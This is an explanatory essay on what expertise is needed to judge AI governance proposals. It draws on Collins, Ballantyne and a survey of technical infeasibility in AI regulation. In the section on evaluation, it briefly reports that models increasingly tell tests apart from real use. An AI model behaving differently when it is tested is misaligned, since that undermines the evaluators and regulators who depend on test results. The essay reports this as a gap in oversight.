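# What Competences a Credible AI Governance Proposal Needs

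## The parts of a governance proposal and the knowledge each part calls on

AI governance covers the laws, agency rules, court decisions, international agreements and company commitments that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. A governance proposal recommends an addition to these, such as a statute, a licensing scheme, an export restriction, a treaty or a new institution. Legislators, academics, companies, think tanks and campaign groups all write such proposals. Most proposals combine claims about how the technology behaves with claims about how judges will interpret a sentence, what an agency can enforce and what other governments will tolerate. Hardly anyone can check all of these claims alone, so readers need to know what kind of knowledge each part of a proposal depends on.

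### Models, chips and the bodies that make rules

Most AI governance proposals concern general-purpose AI models, which can write prose, produce code or analyse images without a separate program for each task. Developers build these models using deep learning. Each model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength called a weight. During training, software runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody programs the resulting skills directly, so even the developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

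The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and gives it broad general knowledge. In post-training they refine it, for instance by rewarding good answers. They then combine the model with a chat window, content filters, web access and other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with this kind of software.

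Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Similar chips run the model when people use it. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People who call a model "large" may mean its training compute or its number of weights.

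Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers give it sets of questions with known answers, try to coax harmful output from it, or measure how much it helps someone with a dangerous task. A company may release a model only for internal use, offer it through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights private, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

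A legislature passes statutes, usually in fairly general terms. An agency fills in the detail, inspects companies and penalises them, within the powers the statute gives it. Courts settle what the words mean when someone contests them, and can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's powers. No legislature has authority over sovereign states, so governments bind themselves by treaty, and a treaty body, such as a secretariat or an inspectorate, can do only what those governments have agreed to.

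### One proposal, five claims

A hypothetical proposal might read, "No model above a set size may be released until a licensed auditor has tested it." Anyone who recommends it as a way to prevent harm is committed to at least five claims. Assessing each claim requires a particular competence, meaning enough knowledge of a field's evidence, and enough skill in interpreting it, to answer the field's questions reliably.

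| Claim | Competence | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Size tracks danger | Machine learning | Dangerous abilities in models of many sizes, small ones included |
| The tests detect the danger | Machine learning | Test results set against what the same models later did in use |
| The words catch the right companies | Legal drafting | Court readings of similar terms; a hostile search for loopholes |
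| An agency has the power and staff | Regulatory experience, institutional knowledge | Statutory powers, budget, vacancies, the record of similar schemes |
| Developers abroad are bound too | Diplomacy | Other governments' interests and their conduct under past agreements |

For most of the past decade, a model's size seemed a reliable guide to its danger, because the best models came out of the largest training runs. That link has weakened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A size limit would miss such a student, but it would still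 pick out the few companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on building a leading system from scratch. Judging how far that makes up for the gap requires knowing how abilities spread from large models to small ones.

On testing, the same report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Some test questions have leaked into training data, many tests cover only a narrow set of tasks, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) had already noted in *Position*, which compares American, European and Chinese policy documents with the technical state of the art, that no evaluation existed for many kinds of risk. If a test draws dangerous help out of a model, it shows that the model can give such help. The invented proposal relies instead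 on clean results, which may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

The wording also causes problems, mainly the word "released". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm even if its developer never deploys it in an outward-facing product. A company could run an untested model on its own computers for a year without releasing it. The word "it" is also unclear. Developers keep changing their systems, and an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so someone has to decide whether the updated model is still the one the auditor tested. A machine learning researcher can list these situations, but it takes a lawyer to know which of them a court would bring under the existing words, and which new words would cover the rest without also covering much of the software industry.

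The claim about the agency draws on two competences that people often confuse. One is regulatory experience, which is knowledge of what happens to a rule once companies start responding to it. Someone with this experience will immediately ask who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, to work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one, and to observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. They also distinguish four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Their judgement is somewhat more credible because several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from a larger market in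 audits. The phrase "a licensed auditor has tested it" could therefore imply much more assurance than any auditor could provide.

Institutional knowledge means knowing the legal powers, budgets, habits and hiring ability of particular bodies. Reuel and colleagues cite dated American figures, published in 2017, in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and more than 65% into industry. They also point to the Boeing 737 groundings. The Federal Aviation Administration had the legal power to examine the flight-control software implicated in the crashes, but its engineers did not fully grasp the risk, and the software was classified as low-risk and so escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed.

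A national law can reach a foreign developer that wants to sell in the country. It has much less hold over one that publishes its weights from a server elsewhere, and in that case the proposal depends on another government. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, studied the equivalent problem in environmental treaties, starting from the premise that international commitments have to become domestic policy before anyone carries them out. Success then depends on the content of the policy, the institutional context, the commitment and capacity of the people in charge, and the support or resistance of the groups it affects. Each signatory to a treaty on model audits would therefore have to answer the questions about wording and staff at home.

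### Why one weak part can sink the whole

Suppose that each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, and that the claims are independent of one another. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An expert in each field might call the proposal promising based on the part they know, and all five experts could be right about their parts even though the proposal as a whole was more likely than not to fail. If the claim about testing drops to 30% and the other four stay at 80%, the total falls to 12%. Raising those four to 100% would bring the total up to only 30%, because the chance that all five claims are true can't exceed the chance that the least likely one is true.

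Political scientists know this calculation from Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's book *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal project to create jobs for minorities in Oakland, California, by building an aircraft hangar and a terminal. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, the project had money, local actors seemed willing and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. The causes were mundane, in that people had to reach one agreement after another and then keep them. If each of twenty such agreements has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all hold is only 36%.

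Taken literally, though, the model implies that government programmes almost never work, but many do. Alexander (1989) re-examined the model in *Improbable Implementation* and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case of how governments carry out policy. The 80% above is also invented, and the multiplication can mislead in at least three ways.

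The claims a proposal depends on may be correlated. Knowing only that each of five claims has an 80% chance of being true, a reader can conclude only that the chance of all five being true is between zero and 80%. A well-funded agency, for example, makes both better tests and firmer enforcement more likely. If the first claim being true raised the chance of each of the other four to 95%, and they were otherwise independent, the chance of all five would be about 65%. Correlation can also lower the chance that a proposal succeeds, as when wording strict enough to cover every developer puts off the foreign governments whose help the proposal needs.

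People can also repair some failures, as when a legislature amends a bad definition or an agency replaces a weak test. If they repaired half of all failures in time, each part's 80% chance of success would rise to 90%, and the chance that every part succeeds would be 59%. Other failures can't be repaired. For example, a better test comes too late for a model whose weights the developer has already published.

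A scheme can also partly succeed. On the original figures, the chance that at least four of the five claims are true is 74%, and a scheme that lacks only foreign reach may still do a lot of good at home. The benefit depends largely on which claim fails. If the tests detect nothing, the scheme gives false reassurance, and foreign participation would spread that reassurance to more countries.

### What it means for a proposal to be credible

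A proposal is credible when its evidence and reasoning are good enough that a careful person who examined them would expect it to work as its supporters say. This is different from being persuasive, having distinguished authors or being likely to pass.

The sociologist Harry Collins showed his own readers that being persuaded by an explanation differs from understanding it. He had spent years among the physicists building LIGO, a detector of gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces a transcript in which the project's director tells him that the 4-kilometre instrument need only match the low noise of a 40-metre prototype, because the extra length will provide the additional sensitivity. Collins stops the transcript there and invites readers who have followed so far to work out his reply. He had asked whether the prototype had run with "power recycling",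 a configuration the large instrument would need. It had not, and the director agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he thought this was a matter of engineering. Few readers who were persuaded by the director would have thought of the question, but his clear explanation had left them feeling that they knew the subject, as a well-written policy brief can.

Credentials are a useful but imperfect clue to competence. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose pastures were reached by fallout from the Chernobyl accident. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew about managing sheep on that land. Government scientists overlooked this knowledge and treated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes in soil and vegetation.

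A proposal's political prospects are separate from its technical merit. Collins and colleagues divide a public decision about technology into a technical phase, concerned with what is true, and a political phase, concerned with what people want. Their example is the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation that its owner planned to sink at sea. Campaigners forced its disposal on land, although everyone in the technical debate eventually agreed that sinking it would have been ecologically sounder. Similarly, a legislature's hostility to model audits is not evidence that the audits would fail to detect danger. Politics does affect credibility when a proposal needs someone's consent to work, as the audit rule needs the consent of foreign governments to bind developers everywhere.

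### Doing the work and speaking the language

Collins and his co-authors also distinguish contributory from interactional expertise among the people who make and judge these claims. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. In AI evaluation, it belongs to a researcher who designs and runs tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and who can tell a faulty test from a safe model. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language and judgment, gained through long contact with practitioners, without the ability to do the work. A legislative aide might acquire it after years of conversation with evaluators. The aide could not build the test, but would know to ask whether the questions had leaked into the training data, and would notice an evasive answer.

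The standard for interactional expertise is high. Collins once passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a blind question-and-answer test, after nearly a decade in the field, and even then the organisers barred mathematical questions and edited the dialogues to hide differences of style. A few briefings fall far short of that preparation. Collins and Evans suggest that people who claim interactional expertise imagine taking such a test and note which questions would defeat them. They also conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle match a practitioner in any test of language alone, though they allow that this may be wrong. With Weinel, they concede that the border between interactional and contributory expertise is blurred, because peer reviewers work mainly through interactional expertise and yet plainly contribute to science.

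Both kinds of expertise are specific to a field. An evaluator skilled at analysing models may read a statute no better than anyone else, and nobody is likely to have contributory expertise in all five competences that the audit rule involves. Interactional expertise lets the specialists work together, since the drafter has to understand the evaluator well enough to write a duty that some test can meet, but it gives them less of a claim to decide. Collins and colleagues hold that in many circumstances someone with only interactional expertise should not exercise the power that goes with a practitioner's responsibility. An aide who asks the evaluator good questions would overstep by ruling on whether the test works. The evaluator would overstep by confidently stating how a court will read "released", which philosophers call "epistemic trespassing".

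## When experts may judge questions outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) describes experts who pass confident judgment on a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for his chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons, and later announced that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran trials and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, while vitamin manufacturers paid for his vitamin C campaign. Most cases in AI governance are harder to spot than Pauling's, because the expert usually knows part of the answer.

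### Ballantyne's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. To be competent in a field, an expert needs enough of both its evidence and its skills.
2. Some questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer takes evidence, skills or both from two or more fields.
3. An expert from one of those fields who knows that she lacks another field's share therefore knows that she reached her answer without something a reliable answer needs.
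4. This gives her a reason to be less confident, unless she has a "defence", which is a reason to think that the gap does no harm in her case.

The first step requires less than it may seem to. Experts can be wrong. Ballantyne, for example, counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day even though many of Newton's views were mistaken. A field can also be much narrower than a university discipline, so someone who trains language models may be an outsider on chip design.

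The third step most needs scrutiny. Ballantyne considers a mechanic who has two reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can sensibly skip the slow one. A machine learning researcher might likewise treat legal evidence as the slow test and skip it. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic knows the quick test is good enough, whereas someone who recognises a question as hybridized has reason to doubt that one field's resources are. That is right if "hybridized" means that the question can't be answered reliably from one field. But two fields' interest in a question isn't enough to justify that doubt, so Ballantyne's reply depends largely on how someone classifies the question.

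The fourth step is about how the expert formed her belief, so the belief may still be true. Ballantyne does not settle how much she should lower her confidence. He also does not object to people investigating questions outside their field, as long as they avoid confident answers.

### Two governance claims

A machine learning researcher might claim that a bill making developers liable for harm will stop them from releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download. The researcher knows that a developer can't monitor, patch or recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. But the forecast also depends on whether a court would hold the original developer responsible for what a stranger did with a modified copy, what insurers would charge for that risk, and how much developers gain from publishing.

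A lawyer might say that a company can remove a person's data from its model because privacy law gives people a right to erasure. The lawyer knows what the law requires, but whether engineers can do it depends on how training works. Each training example adjusts the same set of weights, so there may be no separate record to delete, and training a new model without the data can be very expensive.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives an example from the pandemic. Someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to judge whether lockdowns do more good than harm. A virologist can at least tell that lockdowns are a policy question, but an AI researcher who says a proposal would "kill open models" may not notice that this technical-sounding claim is a prediction about courts and insurers.

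### Three defences

An expert might defend judging a question outside their field by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to add. Ballantyne himself dismisses astrologers' claims because their methods don't work, though he admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks. The defence also covers cases where the other field's evidence could only strengthen the expert's answer. He thinks both situations are uncommon. Evidence in cross-field debates usually points in several directions, and outsiders are too quick to call a field worthless. He says many philosophers from other specialisms have told him that a well-known problem in his own was a waste of time.

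Neither of the invented experts can use this defence. A forecast about a liability rule requires knowledge of liability law, and the legal details might count against it, for example if the bill exempts free releases or protects developers who took reasonable care. The lawyer's claim is about what engineers can do to a machine, so it requires technical knowledge. But each expert could use the defence for a smaller claim. The claim that nobody can recall downloaded weights requires no knowledge of liability law, and the claim that a court could order the company to stop using the model requires very little knowledge of machine learning.

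Experts might also defend judging a question outside their field by saying that their own evidence settles it. Ballantyne asks why, in that case, the specialists are still arguing. In AI policy, an expert can readily answer that some of them are paid to argue, but every side can say this about the others.

This defence works better for rejecting proposals than for endorsing them. One impossible part can be enough to make a proposal fail, so an expert who can show the impossibility doesn't have to know about the rest. An expert who shows that one part works has shown much less about the whole proposal. But even a rejection usually depends on someone's reading of the text. Suppose the researcher proves that only complete retraining removes every trace of a person's data. That is a serious problem for a law that requires every trace to be removed within a few days, but it may not be a problem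 for one that requires "reasonable steps". It takes a lawyer to work out which of these a given bill requires.

Ballantyne expects experts who judge questions outside their field to argue most often that their skills transfer. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who writes about religion, has suggested that he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. A machine learning researcher might similarly say that a statute is a kind of specification, and that reading specifications is their job. A lawyer might say that years of cross-examining expert witnesses have prepared them for any technical subject. Even if both were right about their skills, they would still lack evidence, because the researcher would not have read the cases and the lawyer would not have seen the test results.

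### What the underwater target shows

Psychologists have studied the transfer of skills for more than a century. Ballantyne describes an experiment from 1908 that other researchers repeated in 1941 with boys at an elementary school in Cincinnati. The boys shot at a small underwater target with a BB gun. The experimenters randomly assigned them to two groups and explained refraction, the bending of light as it passes between water and air, to only one group. Refraction made the target appear well away from its real position, so a boy who aimed where he saw it would almost certainly miss. When the experimenters then changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned about refraction needed fewer shots to hit it than the others.

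Geometry shows why the explanation would help at that point. Suppose a boy looks down at the water at 45 degrees. Light bends at the surface, so a pellet that flew straight along his line of sight would pass over the target and reach its depth too far away. With water's refractive index of about 1.33, the miss is about 0.37 times the depth, or 3.7 cm for a target 10 cm down and 7.5 cm for one 20 cm down. A boy who learned by trial and error to aim 4 cm short has the wrong correction for the deeper target, but if he knows where the correction comes from, he can work out that it has to grow with depth.

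So a general principle can help people with a changed version of the same task. The experiment is weak evidence about whether it would help them in another field, because the boys used the same gun in the same setting soon after the lesson, and the experimenters had picked the principle that the task required. The boys also saw immediately whether they had hit the target, whereas someone who forecasts the effects of a liability law may wait years for a result, and people will still disagree about what caused it.

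Ballantyne's other examples are closer to the policy case. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students the same fragmentary, contradictory documents about the Battle of Lexington. Historians with no training in American history explained the events better than the students, but less well than the specialists. Their habit of asking who wrote a document, and why, had carried over. In other studies, skills carried over much less. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling snacks in the street could not solve similar problems on paper in a school setting. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure.

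People can also apply skills where they don't fit. Experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one child who answered 36 explained that this is what you do in problems like that. The two invented experts may be doing something similar. An engineer who reads a statute as if it were code expects each term to have one fixed meaning, while judges interpret terms according to the statute's purpose and earlier cases. A lawyer who thinks of a model as a filing cabinet expects each piece of information to be stored separately, so that someone can remove it.

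In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith complains that Ballantyne offers little evidence beyond the shooting experiment on whether expertise transfers between fields. Smith undercounts the studies, but his complaint has some force because none of them tested engineers on statutes or lawyers on neural networks. He suspects that transfer varies with the pair of fields, and even with the topic.

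Ballantyne's most useful suggestion is to ask for a track record. If a classical pianist claims they can play bebop without having studied it, people will want to hear them play it. Similarly, a machine learning researcher who had written down forecasts of the effects of several earlier laws, and got most of them right, would have good reason to claim that their judgment transfers to policy. Few people in AI policy can produce such a record, partly because there have been few laws to forecast.

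### Learning the other field, or making the claim conditional

Ballantyne thinks an expert without a defence should usually do one of two things. One is to learn the other field. When neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of their science to judge what it implied. Few people on either side of that debate have done the same. Someone who wants to comment on a bill before next month's vote doesn't have time to learn another field.

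The other is to answer only the part of the question that belongs to one's own field, and one way of doing so is to make the claim conditional. An expert can say that if another field establishes *p*, then *q* follows, without claiming to know whether *p* is true. Take the researcher's claim that "this liability rule will kill open models". A conditional version might read:

If courts hold the original developer liable for harm done with modified copies, a company that publishes its model's weights takes on a risk it has no technical way to reduce afterwards, because it can't monitor, patch or recall the copies. If companies would rather stop publishing than carry that risk, the rule will end open releases by the companies it applies to.

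The conditional version is longer but much easier to check, because a liability specialist can assess the first "if" and someone who knows the industry's finances and insurance can assess the second. It also replaces "kill open models" with the narrower "end open releases by the companies it reaches", which leaves out developers abroad. The lawyer's claim becomes "if engineers can remove a person's data from a trained model, this law requires the company to do it", plus a second sentence on what the law requires if they can't.

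Conditional claims can still mislead. When a researcher chooses to discuss a harsh reading of a rule, many readers will assume that reading is likely. A journalist may also drop the "if". It helps to report how plausible named people with relevant expertise consider the condition.

Ballantyne thinks that people have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests that they do it with colleagues from those fields. If a colleague tests an answer and thinks it sounds right, the answer becomes more reasonable to hold. He calls this an "easement", after the legal right to cross someone else's land. But people still have to find the right colleague. A researcher who dislikes a bill can easily find a lawyer who dislikes it too, and may not know that most specialists disagree with them both. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that outsiders have the relevant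 skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but argue that outsiders also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the shape of the other field's debates very seriously.

### Who draws the borders

Fields of knowledge often overlap. A privacy lawyer who has worked with security engineers for ten years may know that a company could keep access logs, even if its spokesman denies it. Finding a particular mistake also takes less knowledge than settling a whole question, so specialists on a joint project are right to interrupt each other. Ballantyne's principle can accommodate this, since it doesn't fault a lawyer who has the relevant evidence and skills. But his metaphor of trespassing makes any judgment outside one's field look suspicious until someone justifies it, which is a poor starting point for work that needs several professions. It is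 better to start by asking whether the particular claim falls inside the overlap. The overlap includes the privacy lawyer's claim about logs, but probably not a claim about removing data from a model's weights.

*Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, reports that they found it hard to define expertise in practice. Some thought their training might let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson but less than a specialist. One was troubled by colleagues who move between areas without saying which ones they have expertise in.

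Smith's objection is more hostile. He asks who has the right to decide where one field ends and another begins. Ballantyne relies on the judgment of philosophers of religion when he lists Dawkins as a trespasser. But Dawkins had by then been writing mainly about religion for at least a decade, and Smith's readers told him that many scholars of religious studies regard the philosophers as trespassers too. Communities of experts largely certify one another, and Smith thinks some of them claim authority over a subject without the knowledge to justify it, which he calls "epistemic squatting". Chemistry has a check on this because chemists can make things happen that cranks can't, but other fields have weaker checks or none.

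Ballantyne has a partial answer, since he defines expertise by evidence and skills and separates it from social standing. But someone still has to decide which evidence is relevant, and that will usually be the people already in the field. This is a serious worry in AI governance because the field is young and few of its proposals have been in force long enough for anyone to see how they turned out, so "AI policy expert" is often a label that colleagues have given each other. Being in the field is therefore weak evidence that someone can answer a particular question about, say, liability.

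Collins and colleagues propose a way to decide which kinds of expertise a technical question needs. They note that politicians and the public have got this wrong, and so have scientists, as when British officials overlooked what the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew. They would give the task to a panel of specialists and suitably informed social scientists, whom they call "the Owls" because owls can turn their heads to look both ways. All three work in a school of social sciences, so the proposal would give their own profession a role, but it would also keep any single field from deciding alone which expertise is needed.

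### The benefits of trespassing

Smith also says that Ballantyne counts the harms of trespassing but leaves out the benefits. Outsiders bring new ideas. In one study he cites, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters why people avoid wearing uncomfortable safety gear and how to fix this, and each group was better at thinking of novel solutions for the other fields than for its own. Outsiders can also make insiders work harder, as Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. They are also freer to contradict a consensus. Early in the Covid pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued against official guidance on masks, and the health authorities later came to agree with her.

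The safety-gear study measured novelty, and Ballantyne doesn't object to outsiders suggesting new ideas for specialists to test. The mask case is a better counterexample because a confident outsider was right on a matter of life and death. But Smith concedes that many other confident outsiders in the same pandemic were cranks, so a list of successes doesn't show how often such outsiders are right.

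Pavličić, Dimitrijević and colleagues (2024) argue in *Friend or Foe?* that some significant scientific discoveries would not have happened without trespassers, but their argument faces the same difficulty. They add that trespassing is now practically unavoidable, that some so-called trespassers are reliable sources, and that a wholly negative view of trespassing would cast doubt on every interdisciplinary field. They want a more charitable attitude and public education to help people tell true information from false.

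Ballantyne and his critics can both be right, because he is concerned with what an individual should believe and they are largely concerned with what is good for a community. A science can benefit from overconfident people if other scientists test their ideas and discard the bad ones. Legislatures are much worse at catching bad ideas. If a confident outsider persuades a committee to adopt an unworkable duty, companies may spend years trying to comply before anyone repeals it. So the case for tolerating bold trespassers is good while people are collecting ideas for a bill, and gets weaker as the vote approaches.

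Another gap in Ballantyne's principle is that it applies only to experts who recognise that they are trespassing. He expects many not to, because they lack the knowledge that would show them their mistakes. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* locates the wrong in the abuse of expert authority, so its account covers these experts too. An example would be an open letter from two hundred computer science professors about how courts will read a bill, whether or not the professors had noticed that they were writing about law. Readers of such a letter can ask how much of it they would believe without the signatures.

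### Whether fluency is enough to judge a proposal

People who judge whole proposals mostly have to rely on interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field without the ability to do its work. Scholars disagree about how much fluency they need. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object to the prominence of the "imitation game", the blind test in which Collins passed as a physicist. They would count as an interactional expert anyone who knows a field's key concepts, speaks its language, understands its community, and can "interact interestingly" and productively with its practitioners.

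Plaisance and Kennedy's main example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and changed how researchers ran drug trials. Researchers assumed that they had to show a drug was safe before it was right to prescribe it. The activists replied that patients with a fatal disease and no effective treatment might reasonably prefer a risky drug to nothing. Plaisance and Kennedy doubt that the activists would have passed as medical researchers, since the activists were openly critical and many lacked academic training. The activists were useful because they had a different point of view, which a test that rewards sounding like an insider would tend to screen out.

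Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the imitation game. They fear an "interactional expertise lite" that would admit anyone with strong views. Their test case is the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents had much at stake and had thought hard about the subject, and many believed they understood the science. Collins and Evans want a definition that excludes them from the technical question of what the vaccine does. They complain that Plaisance and Kennedy give no way of telling who really speaks a field's language.

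They suggest checks of their own, such as how long a person has spent talking with the specialists and whether the person knows, without being told, which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Other gravitational-wave physicists ignored it, but someone who had only read the literature would not have known that. A legislative aide who finds a paper announcing a way to make models forget data with little computation is in the same position, and needs to know whether researchers who work on the problem believe it.

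A person can know exactly what a community thinks and reject it, as the AIDS activists did, so this check need not favour people who agree with the insiders, which is what Smith warns about. On the whole, Collins and Evans are more convincing where a technical fact is in dispute, since "interacting interestingly" is too easy to claim, while Plaisance and Kennedy are more convincing about which questions get asked. The activists' best-known challenge was partly about how much risk a dying patient may accept, which laboratory skill cannot settle.

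Collins and colleagues also argue that specialists who bring technical skills into a new field need interactional expertise, or fluency, in that field for the transfer to succeed. Without it, they can still supply a self-contained piece of work, such as the solution to a set of equations, for people in the field to use. On this view, a machine learning researcher who knows no law can give a drafter an estimate of what retraining a model would cost, but should let the drafter decide what the estimate means for the bill.

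Fluency may matter more when the public has something at stake. Collins and Evans revisit a thought experiment in which strong gravitational waves, combined with living near power lines, cause cancer. Physicists have rejected claims to have detected such strong waves, and as a matter of physics they should continue to. But scientists tend to play down remaining uncertainty to get on with their work, and an informed outsider might prompt them to tell the government how sure they are. If an evaluator says that a model is safe to release, the aide could likewise ask how likely that finding is to be wrong, and whether the evaluator would give the same answer if a mistake might kill people.

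## Machine learning knowledge and requirements called technically infeasible

Machine learning researchers who object to a governance proposal often say that one of its requirements is technically infeasible. They are the right people to ask about which methods exist and how well they work. But "infeasible" can mean at least five things, and a lawmaker should respond differently to each.

| Meaning | Example | Sensible response |
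|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | A risk score that is fair to two groups by every common measure | Drop the requirement, or choose which part to keep |
| No known method | Recognising any AI-written text, even if it carries no mark | Fund research and add the duty later |
| A method that works unreliably | Hidden marks in short texts | Soften the duty to match what the method can do |
| A method that costs too much | Retraining a large model after every request to delete data | Phase the duty in |
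| Too vague to test | Data "free of errors" | Define the terms |

The claim that a requirement is impossible in principle is the strongest of these claims and the hardest to establish, but it is true of some fairness requirements. Suppose a bank's software predicts which borrowers will default, and 500 of 1,000 young applicants and 200 of 1,000 older applicants would default. In both groups, the software flags 80% of those who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default. Among the young, it flags 400 defaulters and 100 of the 500 people who would repay, a false alarm rate of 20%. Among the older applicants, it flags 160 defaulters and 40 of the 800 who would repay, a rate of 5%. As long as the default rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, engineers can equalise the false alarm rates only by making one of the other two figures unequal. Lawmakers who want all three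 to be equal therefore have to give one up, and choosing which is a decision about values.

A researcher's claim that no method is known can go out of date, so readers should check its date. An unreliable method may still be good enough, depending on how much harm its mistakes do. A detector that wrongly accuses one student in 400 is a bad basis for expulsions, but it could help a fact-checker decide which pictures to look at first. Google may easily afford to meet a requirement that would ruin a start-up. If a requirement is too vague, someone has to define it before anyone can judge whether it is feasible.

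Most claims of infeasibility also depend on the unstated assumption that the company keeps its product. For example, a company that can't delete one person's data from a model can delete the model, and one that can't control copies of its weights can decide not to publish them. Researchers can tell a legislature that a product is incompatible with a duty, but they have no special authority on whether to give up the product or the duty.

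### The 2024 survey and what has changed since

Reuel and colleagues compared several governments' requirements with the technical state of the art in June 2024. For the European Union, they used the AI Act, a general law on AI that had won final approval the month before. For the United States, they used the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document from 2022, and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. For China, they used the 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", which cover deepfakes. They sorted the requirements under four headings: data, compute, models, and user interaction and output.

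On data, they found that the AI Act called on developers to reduce bias, although no accepted framework existed for turning fairness into a technical measure. American and Chinese texts called for privacy protection, but attackers could prompt language models into revealing personal information, and no robust defence existed. Under the Blueprint, people should have a say in how others use their data, but outsiders could rarely find out what a model's training data contained without access to the model.

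The gap on compute was instead in enforcement. The EU and the US both required developers to report very large training runs, which developers could easily do, but the authorities had no way to check whether someone was training a large model without reporting it. A requirement can therefore be feasible for a company to meet but infeasible for an agency to enforce.

In the category of models, Reuel and colleagues listed the difficulty of keeping weights from leaking, along with the missing safety tests. Researchers had suggested marking models so that a leak could be traced to its source, or building models that destroy themselves, but neither idea was ready for use. The category of output included Chinese rules that told providers to keep their algorithms oriented towards "mainstream values". Training could push a model towards chosen values without guaranteeing that it would stick to them,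 and users could get around the restrictions. Unmarked AI-generated content was difficult to detect in every medium. Reuel and colleagues used these gaps to argue for more of the kind of research they do, so they had some reason to present problems as unsolved but solvable.

A year later, in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, one of them (Bucknall, 2025) thought the disconnect between policy and technical reality had been shrinking. Progress since then has been greatest on marking AI-generated content, where the EU now has detailed rules that large developers have agreed to follow. On safety testing, the evaluation gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes remains open. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed its requirements without solving the technical problems.

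### Data "free of errors"

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The first draft was the European Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). Its Article 10 required the data used to train and test these systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

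In *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Liza, a computer scientist at the University of East Anglia, objected to the last two requirements. She argued that nobody can evaluate whether a data set is complete, because no theory gives the amount of data that a deep learning model needs. Developers rely on rules of thumb and then test the result. She also objected that "error" was undefined. If people have labelled pictures as cats or dogs, a wrong label is an error, but much modern training uses unlabelled text or images, and it is unclear what would count as an error there. Liza also quoted another researcher, Fiazza, who said that a data set for medical robotics would have to account for rare diseases and unusual anatomy.

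These objections involve more than one kind of infeasibility. "Error" was too vaguely defined to test for. Completeness, taken literally, is impossible in principle, since a finite sample of patients can't include every future patient. Even if "error" were clearly defined, eliminating every error would be infeasible at scale. If human checkers correctly classify 99.9% of a million labels, a thousand mistakes remain.

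Liza's argument about quantity is weaker. The draft asked for "a prior assessment" of how much data a system needed and whether that data was available. She showed that nobody can calculate the exact amount in advance, but an assessment can be a reasoned estimate, which engineers routinely make.

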